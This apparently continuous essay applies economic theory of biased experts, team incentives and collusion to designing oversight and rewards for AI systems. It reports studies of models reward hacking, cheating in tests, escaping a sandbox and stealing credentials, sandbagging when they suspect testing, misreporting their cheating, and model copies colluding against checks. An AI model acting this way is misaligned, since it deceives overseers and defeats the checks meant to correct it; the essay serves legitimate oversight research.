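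Giving the overseer more power isn't always better, though. Suppose the surgeon has a bias of 0.3 with probability *p* and no bias otherwise. With the same manager, the patient should let the manager only approve or reject if *p* is below about 9%, set limits if *p* is between 9% and 12%, and control the score if *p* is higher. A manager who controls the score always moves the setting to *θ* + 0.1, which makes an unbiased surgeon's choices worse.

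Bergemann and colleagues also found a way to keep the overseer's bias out of the result. The manager reports the surgeon's bias as *r*, and the report fixes his score:

- He loses 2*r* times the setting he chooses, which exactly cancels a bias of *r*.
- He may choose any setting from 0 to 1, or one of two extremes, say 1.6 and −0.6 on a dial that goes that far. Each extreme earns a bonus of 0.36.

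With this bonus, he prefers 1.6 only when his remaining bias would take him above 1, and −0.6 only when it would take him below 0. If the manager truthfully reports 0.4, this leaves him with no bias and he chooses *θ*. The manager would rather he chose *θ* + 0.1 and could report 0.3 to get that, but he would then jump to 1.6 whenever *θ* was above 0.9. The manager's expected loss is 0.030 from this lie and 0.010 from the truth.

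The patient only needs to know a limit on the manager's bias. If the bias is at most *w* in either direction, the upper extreme has to be above 1 + *w* + √(*w*² + 2*w*), which is 1.56 when *w* is 0.1.

The design's weak point is that the manager must know the surgeon's bias exactly. A manager who honestly reported 0.35 would send the surgeon to 1.6 in 5% of cases, and the patient would lose 0.022 on average instead of nothing. If the patient knew only that the manager's bias was below 1, the extreme would have to be above 3.73, and she would lose at least 0.38 from the same mistake. The threat works only if she lets the surgeon use the extreme settings, so the design suits decisions where an occasional extreme choice is survivable.

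### Rewards that link rivals

A principal without an overseer may be able to use two experts to correct each other. Suppose two surgeons each set the laser for one of the patient's eyes, and both eyes need *θ*. The surgeons' biases are 0.2 and −0.2, so if left alone, each causes her a loss of 0.04, for a total of 0.08.

Now she deducts 4.5 times the squared gap between the surgeons' settings from each of their scores. Each surgeon shifts their setting towards the other's, and in equilibrium they choose *θ* + 0.02 and *θ* − 0.02. Her total loss falls to 0.0008.

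The 4.5 depends on a parameter *η*, which the principal sets to 0.1 here. In equilibrium the gap between the two actions is *η* times the difference between the biases, and her total loss is *η*²/2 times the square of that difference. She can make the loss as small as she likes by lowering *η*, which penalises disagreement more heavily.

But penalising disagreement only brings the experts' choices closer together, and they could agree on the wrong value. Surgeons with biases of 0.5 and 0.1 would leave the same gap of 0.04 while choosing *θ* + 0.32 and *θ* + 0.28. The principal can work out from the gap how far apart the biases are, but not what they are, so she needs to know how one bias depends on the other. In the example they are equal and opposite, so the midpoint is always right. If she knew instead that the second surgeon's bias was always half the first's and in the opposite direction,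 she would penalise the first more heavily (about 6.2 times the squared gap, against 2.8), and both would again choose values close to *θ*.

Bergemann and colleagues assume such a rule, and they also assume that the two biases are always in opposite directions. They leave open what to do when biases vary independently. For AI systems, a shared bias may be the greater worry. If both surgeons overshoot by 0.2, they agree, so the penalty is zero and the patient still loses 0.08.

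### Teams that share a reward

Principals can also link experts' rewards by basing them on a joint result. Economists have studied for fifty years when this is better than making experts compete. In *Should they compete or should they cooperate?*, Martimort, Fleckinger and Roux (2024) conclude that the answer depends on the technology, what the principal can observe and how people in the organisation behave.

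The classic difficulty with sharing is *free riding*. Suppose two surgeons write a report together. Effort *a* costs a surgeon *a*²/2 and adds *a* to the report's value. The surplus, which is the value minus the costs, is largest when each puts in 1, and it is then 2 − 1 = 1. If they split the value equally, each gets only half of what his effort adds, so he puts in 0.5, and the surplus falls to 0.75. Ten surgeons sharing equally would put in 0.1 each and produce a surplus of 0.95 instead of the maximum of 5.

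Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule for dividing exactly what a team produces among its members can lead to first-best effort. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. At first-best effort, a member who slacks just enough to cut the team's value by $1 saves himself effort worth about $1. To deter him, the rule must take about $1 from him. Since nobody can see who slacked, it must take about $1 from every member. With ten members that is about $10, but the team has only $1 less to share.

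Holmström's remedy is to let somebody outside the team keep the difference. For example, the patient could pay each of the two surgeons 0.6 if the report is worth 2 and nothing if it is worth less. Each gains 0.1 by doing his part, and she keeps 0.8. But a surgeon who expects his colleague to do nothing will do nothing too, because reaching the target alone would cost him 2. The patient would also gain by getting one of them to slack a little, because she would owe nothing for a report worth 1.99.

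Training rewards don't have to balance a budget, so a developer can give every member of a team the whole value as its score. Each member then gets the full benefit of its own effort. Principals who pay in money can balance the budget by making teams compete. *A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes that the team that contributes least pay the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference between their contributions. In the paper's experiment, contributions came close to the optimum when the payment was set at the right level.

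#### When nobody feels responsible

Teams may also fail when the principal could punish everyone but doesn't want to punish the innocent. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) models a project that needs help from at least two people, where anyone could take charge and ask for it. If a jointly responsible team fails, the principal can't tell who should have stepped forward, so she blames nobody. The members expect this, so nobody steps forward. Naming one person responsible solves the problem, but only if the principal can't blame the others.

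AI teams show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the models had to choose what to give up. A team of one manager and eight coders caught fewer cases than a single agent running the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

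Agents in the sepsis teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, and were less likely to fix it when they saw it miss patients. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The link between these behaviours and the scores was weaker for the news task. Another Claude model classified the behaviours from the transcripts and had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its classifications.

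Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. A written safety specification combined with one coder who had authority to change anything worked best. Li and Schnedler's model would predict this, but these agents had no reward at stake, so they weren't free riding in Holmström's sense. Srinivasan and colleagues think the agents were keeping to their assigned tasks, as they had been trained to.

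### Collusion

All these arrangements assume that each expert acts alone. In an equilibrium, no expert can gain by deviating alone, but experts may still gain by deviating together. There may also be another equilibrium that they prefer. Under peer prediction, for example, two surgeons could earn more by calling every eye suitable than by reporting honestly, without having to trust each other.

Experts who can make binding deals can raise their scores by lying together. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, a problem shows up on only one of two surgeons' scans. An honest surgeon expects a peer score of 2/3. If both always report a clear scan, each gets 7/9, and the patient has surgery even when her eye is unsuitable. Either surgeon could get 1 by breaking the deal and reporting a problem, so they need some way to enforce it. If the principal multiplies the scores by 5,000 to deter individual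 lies, the gain from this deal grows by the same factor.

The overseer and the expert could also collude. In the design with extreme settings, the manager loses 0.02 by falsely reporting the surgeon's bias as 0.3, while the surgeon gains about 0.12 because the lower report reduces his deductions. The surgeon could therefore cover the manager's loss and still come out ahead. The patient can shrink the surgeon's gain by adding a bonus to his score that rises with the reported bias but is otherwise fixed, so it doesn't affect the setting he chooses.

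#### What Laffont and Martimort showed

In standard theory, the revelation principle for groups assumes that side deals between experts are unenforceable or that the principal can prevent them for free, as Martimort and Laffont (1997) point out in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*. They studied experts who can coordinate their reports and pay each other but still keep secrets from one another.

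*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) studies a government that asks two people how much they would value a public project, such as a bridge, and then decides how much to build and what to charge each of them. Their valuations may be correlated. A go-between offers them a deal specifying what each will report and who will pay whom. The government can limit its search to mechanisms under which the go-between can do no better than leave the reports unchanged, much as the revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms in which people report honestly.

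How much collusion costs the government depends on what the two people know about each other:

- **If their valuations are independent,** collusion costs it nothing. It does as well as if they couldn't collude, though still short of the first best.
- **If their valuations are weakly correlated,** collusion does damage. Without it, the government could reach the first best by using each report to check the other, as peer scoring does. That takes large rewards and penalties, which are just what the pair can exploit together. The government now has to leave people with high valuations some of the gain, and it builds too little unless both valuations are high.
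- **If their valuations are almost perfectly correlated,** the result depends on whether they can prove their valuations to each other. If they can't, the government gets close to the first best by cancelling the project whenever the reports differ, which seldom happens when both are honest. If they can, it does best to build the same amount whether one or both report a low valuation.

Even the best mechanism has other equilibria. In one of them, which exists when correlation is weak, one person always claims a low valuation and the other tells the truth. Laffont and Martimort don't see this as a problem because the pair gain nothing from it overall.

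#### Copies of one model

Two copies of an AI model that see the same evidence know almost the same things and may have no secrets from each other. In Laffont and Martimort's model, two people with perfectly correlated valuations who share what they know are equivalent to a single person with their combined interests. If the two copies fit that model, asking the second adds no check on the first.

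Copies may not need a go-between either. A surgeon who considers breaking a deal assumes that his colleague will keep it. A copy that expects the other copy to reason exactly as it does may conclude that they will either both keep the deal or both break it. In the example with two scans, it would then keep the deal, because it prefers 7/9 to 2/3. Other AI systems could also find deals easier to enforce than people do, since UK AISI notes that they may be able to show each other some of their code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible. UK AISI also lists as an open problem what "independent" has to mean when a safety scheme relies on independent models.

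Sharing a model doesn't make collusion certain. DeepMind's critic rarely conceded to a copy of itself, because each role learned from its own reward.

#### Repeated contact

People who can't sign a contract may still collude if they expect to meet again. Suppose a clinic pays $100 to whichever of two surgeons writes the better report, and writing a report properly takes $30 worth of work. If both work or both slack off, each has an even chance of winning.

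| | Colleague works | Colleague slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon works** | $20 | $70 |
| **Surgeon slacks** | $0 | $50 |

In a single contest, each surgeon does best to work, whatever the other does. But both would prefer that they both slack and get $50 each. If they compete repeatedly, they can agree to slack, each threatening to work in every later contest if the other ever works. A surgeon who breaks the deal gains $20 now and loses $30 in every later contest, so the deal holds if the chance of another contest is always at least 40%.

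A principal who saves money by leaving the experts less makes collusion easier to sustain. If the work costs them $45, honest competition leaves each with only $5, and a 10% chance of meeting again is enough to sustain the deal. *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, an experiment on paying people by comparison with one another, starts from the hypothesis that schemes are more prone to collusion when they leave people less for competing honestly. Paying more is not always safer, however. Ishihara and Muramoto (2019) show in *Cooperation or Collusion?* that when experts can monitor each other, a generous relationship gives each more to lose by letting the other down. That can support hard work as well as collusion.

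#### What the principal can prevent

With zero-sum scores, such as Hudson's, the experts can't all raise their scores together, so no deal can benefit all of them if they care only about their scores. But the surgeons competing for $100 were also dividing a fixed sum, and they still gained from colluding because it saved them effort. Experts can also share an interest in the decision. Two debaters who both want the patient to have surgery could take turns losing on purpose without lowering their average scores. Higher stakes make it more tempting to betray such a deal once, but are less effective against experts who expect to meet again.

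Choosing different experts helps when it gives them opposed interests, as with the surgeons whose biases are 0.2 and −0.2. If they colluded to maximise their combined payoff under the penalty for disagreement, they would end up about 0.01 from *θ* instead of 0.02, which is better for the patient. Laffont and Martimort found that collusion is also easier to guard against when experts have independent information. But then one expert's report no longer helps to check another's, so this protection is unavailable where peer scores are needed.

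Keeping experts apart stops them from negotiating, pooling information and arranging payments. They can still separately settle on the same uninformative answer, and experts who see only the results of past rounds can still learn to be lenient with each other. A developer can make that harder by pairing each AI system with a new partner each round and erasing its memory of earlier rounds, though this does little to stop copies that reason alike from coordinating. UK AISI warns that AI systems may coordinate without communicating, on actions that people wouldn't think to look for. Isolation is also a drawback when experts are supposed to cooperate. In the sepsis task, a group chat partly closed the safety gap for teams of the two most capable models.

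## Testing whether the experts respond as assumed

A designer can prove that honesty earns the highest expected score and still end up with dishonest experts. A surgeon might work out from the rules that honesty scores best, but a model in training learns mostly by trial and error. It produces different answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely, so it can't learn a strategy it never tries.

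Learning is also slow when the best strategy is only slightly better than the others. Suppose an expert's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and honesty earns 0.01 more on average than a convenient lie. Someone comparing the two averages would need about 20,000 tries of each before the difference was twice its standard error. If honesty earned 0.1 more, they would need only 200 of each. Rational proofs are an extreme case, because a small error there barely lowers the expert's average score.

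When several experts learn together, each one's best strategy keeps changing. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners adapting to each other can cycle through strategies without settling on the equilibrium, which is to choose at random. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers had to cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value to keep the solver and critic stable.

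Even if training finds the best strategy, the expert may behave differently afterwards. A finished model is often used where nobody scores it, so its behaviour depends on the habits and aims it acquired in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. It learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been, and during training it scored just as well as an agent that pursued the coin would have.

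### Whether models follow a stated incentive

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether language models respond to incentives as Holmström's theory of teams predicts. Two agents must each choose from a list of options with visible values. One option on each list is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or it can give up that reward and lose a further *k* to run a query that reveals the other agent's unsafe option. After the query, it can post a warning.

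To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team succeeded if the model made the query and failed if it didn't. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share *α* of it. Making the query therefore changed the model's own payoff by

*α* − 0.35 − *k*,

so a model that wanted only its own payoff would switch to querying once its share passed 0.35 + *k*. If the query cost 0.10, for example, the switch would come at a share of 45%. The team as a whole always gained from a query, because *k* was never more than 0.40.

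Malenfant tried 67 combinations of cost and share and recorded 3,015 decisions by each of five models. The second column below gives the average distance between the predicted switching point and the share at which each model began to query more than half the time.

| Model | Error in switching point | Queried when it cost reward | Queried when both choices paid the same | Queried when it paid more |
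|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | No switch | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | No switch | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like experts who care only about their score. Opus did so only near the switching point. Just below that point, Opus queried 15% of the time, but it queried much more often in some cases where querying lowered its score by more. Fable hardly responded to the incentive.

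Misunderstanding doesn't explain these differences. When Malenfant asked which choice would earn more, four of the models always answered correctly, and Nemotron did 99.7% of the time. Fable typically acknowledged that it would earn 0.05 more by not querying, then refused to let the other agent make an unsafe choice for such a small gain.

The assumption of pure score-seeking therefore fits some models in this game and fails badly for others. But the reward was only a number in a prompt, not something the models were trained on. Sol may simply have followed an instruction to maximise the payoff described. If Fable's real training rewarded putting safety first, Fable may have done what earned it rewards there, and even a pure reward-seeker might have made the same choices. The prompt also asked each model to include a check on safety or format in its explanation, which may have drawn attention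 to the hazard.

Fable's behaviour changed when Malenfant removed the script and let both agents play the whole game. Fable then queried 56% of the time when queries were free, 6% when they cost 0.15 and never when they cost 0.40. Sol departed from the theory by following the joint payoff more closely than the equilibrium. If its partner queries, an agent gains by not querying once the cost passes 0.15, but the two do better together if both keep querying until the cost reaches 0.30. Sol still queried 80% of the time at a cost of 0.25, and 4% at 0.40.

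#### A shortcut the theory left out

Malenfant also used a method in which a model reviews its own results and rewrites its instructions to raise its score. The success rate of Muse Spark's teams rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to almost zero. The unsafe option had always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions were to avoid the highest-valued option. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

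The predicted switching point was valid only if a query was the only way to learn about the hazard, but the optimisation found another way. Malenfant prevented this by using sets of games that looked identical but had different hazards, and giving credit for a query only if it improved the result in every game of the set. With the resulting instructions, Muse Spark queried every time and succeeded in all three versions.

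### Whether training produces systems that want reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training by reward doesn't generally produce systems that seek reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. A model that earns rewards for helpful answers may acquire a habit of helping without caring about reward. Turner later limited the claim to a common family of methods that adjust a model directly according to the rewards its behaviour received.

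Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes how training could produce reward-seekers. A model that understands its own training can do well on almost any task by working out what the grader rewards. Training would favour this reward-seeker over a model that aims only to help, because the helpful model loses points whenever the grader prefers something else. The reward-seeker might value reward for its own sake, or it might seek reward so that training leaves its other goals alone and it can pursue them later.

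Turner denies that reward-seeking is automatic, and Carlsmith argues only that it is plausible, so both could be right. We can't tell how common reward-seeking is by observing models in training, because a helpful model and a reward-seeking one behave alike as long as the grader rewards help.

Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents with these preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task.

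| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It also grew, on average, in tests of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The effect changed much less when the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, such as one between users and leadership.

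This is strong evidence that a model can come to care about what its grader rewards, but it comes from a single training run. Reading the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. And since the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, a model that showed no effect might still be a reward-seeker.

#### A model trained where cheating pays

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and they found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task.

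This model has nearly the motives that a theory of score-seeking experts assumes, but it could still defeat most of the theory's mechanisms. The proofs for those mechanisms assume that experts can raise their scores only through reports and permitted actions, so they don't cover an expert that can steal the answers or alter its grade.

Similar training can also leave different models with different dispositions. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, two models learned from examples of exploits, and each then found about 35% of a new set when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits about 25% of the time and Qwen 3 32B less than 5%. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models that learned to cheat sometimes misbehaved in other ways too, but not at a consistently high rate across training runs.

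Rewards can clearly change behaviour. DeepMind's solver, for example, stopped giving the wrong answers it was prompted to give. But such a change doesn't by itself show that a model is seeking reward. The newer experiments do show that some models act on their beliefs about reward. Turner was right that models don't do this automatically, so a designer has to measure it in the model she plans to use.

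### How often models cheat

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that earlier systems mostly stumbled on simple tricks or took a long time to learn them, whereas recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and plan accordingly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they could tell that users didn't want this. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

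UK AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that broke an explicit rule or went outside the permitted scope. All five models cheated, though they weren't prompted to. Another model checked their reasoning and actions, and because it may have missed some cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* adds that when testers asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time. A model's statements about cheating are therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

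Some AI models cheat far more often than others. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which AI agents could cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated 4.1% of the time, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

Even an agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent ones. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day.

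#### Models that recognise tests

A low rate is less reassuring if the model knew it was being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in a prompt, one model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. A reward-seeker can therefore pass a test for reward-seeking. This was one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training, though they aren't sure the method will work on future models, which might notice the change.

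A model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. They also describe a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Its score was a poor guide to what it could do, as it would be for an expert that hides its ability. Anthropic adds that its audits may not predict behaviour outside them, for the same reason.

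### People who are honest against their interest

Human experts don't always maximise their pay either. Economists have studied this with credence goods, such as medical advice and car repairs, which buyers may never be able to judge. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter recreated such markets in a laboratory with 936 participants. Sellers learned whether a buyer had a minor or a major problem, and could then provide a cheap treatment, which solved only minor problems, or an expensive one, which solved both.

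In some versions, nothing stopped a seller from providing the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. If sellers cared only about money, they would always do this, and buyers who expected it would stay away. But some sellers provided the expensive treatment when a buyer needed it, though this earned them less, and some buyers took the chance.

But their honesty didn't make the market work well. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment helped a great deal, as theory predicts. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received made little difference, although theory predicts that it should help too. In theory, sellers will set prices that make both treatments equally profitable and then, with no financial reason to prefer either, provide the right one. Kerschbamer, Sutter and Dulleck (2017) concluded that sellers differ in how they feel about the buyer's gains, and that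 these feelings affect which treatment they provide when both are equally profitable.

Designers should therefore avoid mechanisms that work only if an indifferent expert happens to choose the option they want. Such choices are hard to predict, and they varied widely among Malenfant's models. When both options earned the same score, Nemotron queried 3% of the time, Sol 69%, and Opus and Fable every time.

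Incentives also matter for experts with honest motives. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops. The average bill was more than 80% higher when they told the shop that insurance would pay. Because the researchers knew what was wrong with each computer, they could tell how much of the increase came from unnecessary parts and overcharging for labour.

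### A test procedure

A designer can test an AI expert in much the same way, with cases whose answers she knows but the judge doesn't. AI researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the model knows more than the judge but less than the specialists who supply the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022. The test measures how close the judge can get to the specialists' answers with the model's help. For eye surgery, the judges could be people without medical training, and the cases could be earlier patients whose results specialists have confirmed.

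1. **Choose the cases.** The designer should hide the answers from the expert as well as the judge, and keep some cases out of training. DeepMind's researchers set aside half of their mathematics problems. Rewards on the training problems overstated results on new ones, and did so more when true answers set the reward than when the judge did. Even an accurate score can therefore teach a model things that don't carry over.
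2. **Vary the incentive.** She should predict where the expert will change its behaviour, as Malenfant did, and then check. Some cases should make lying pay more than honesty, some should make them pay the same, and some should have no visible score. She should also scramble any clue that might let the expert succeed without doing the work.
3. **Track the score and the true quality separately.** The score shows what the judge believes, and only the hidden answers show whether the judge is right.

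Suppose a judge accepts or rejects 100 answers at two points in training, and the expert's score is the share that the judge accepts.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 65 of 70 | 59 of 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 30 | 36 of 40 |
| Expert's score | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between verdict and truth | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Someone who saw only the score would think the expert had improved. In the last row, "accepted" and "right" count as 1 and their opposites as 0. DeepMind's researchers used this measure and defined reward hacking as a fall in it during training. A judge who accepts answers at random gets about zero on it, however many of the answers are right.

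The designer should decide what will count as failure before she sees the results, or she may be tempted to explain bad ones away. The mechanism has failed if any of these happens by more than chance could explain:

- the score rises while the share of right answers or the judge's correlation with the truth falls;
- the expert doesn't change its behaviour within an agreed distance of the predicted point;
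- the quality of its work drops when it has reason to think that nobody is scoring it;
- its success disappears when she scrambles a clue.

A single confirmed case of tampering with the score should also count, because the proof no longer applies to an expert that can do this.

If the expert ignores the incentive, a better scoring formula probably won't help, so she has to change its training or restrict what it can do. If it follows the incentive but its work gets worse, she needs a better measure or a better judge.

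Ruling out rare cheating takes many trials. An expert that cheats 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without cheating. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials with no cheating. The trials must also resemble real work closely enough that the expert can't tell the difference. A tester can check this by running some of the same cases as obvious tests. If the expert behaves better in those, she should disregard them and judge it by the realistic ones.
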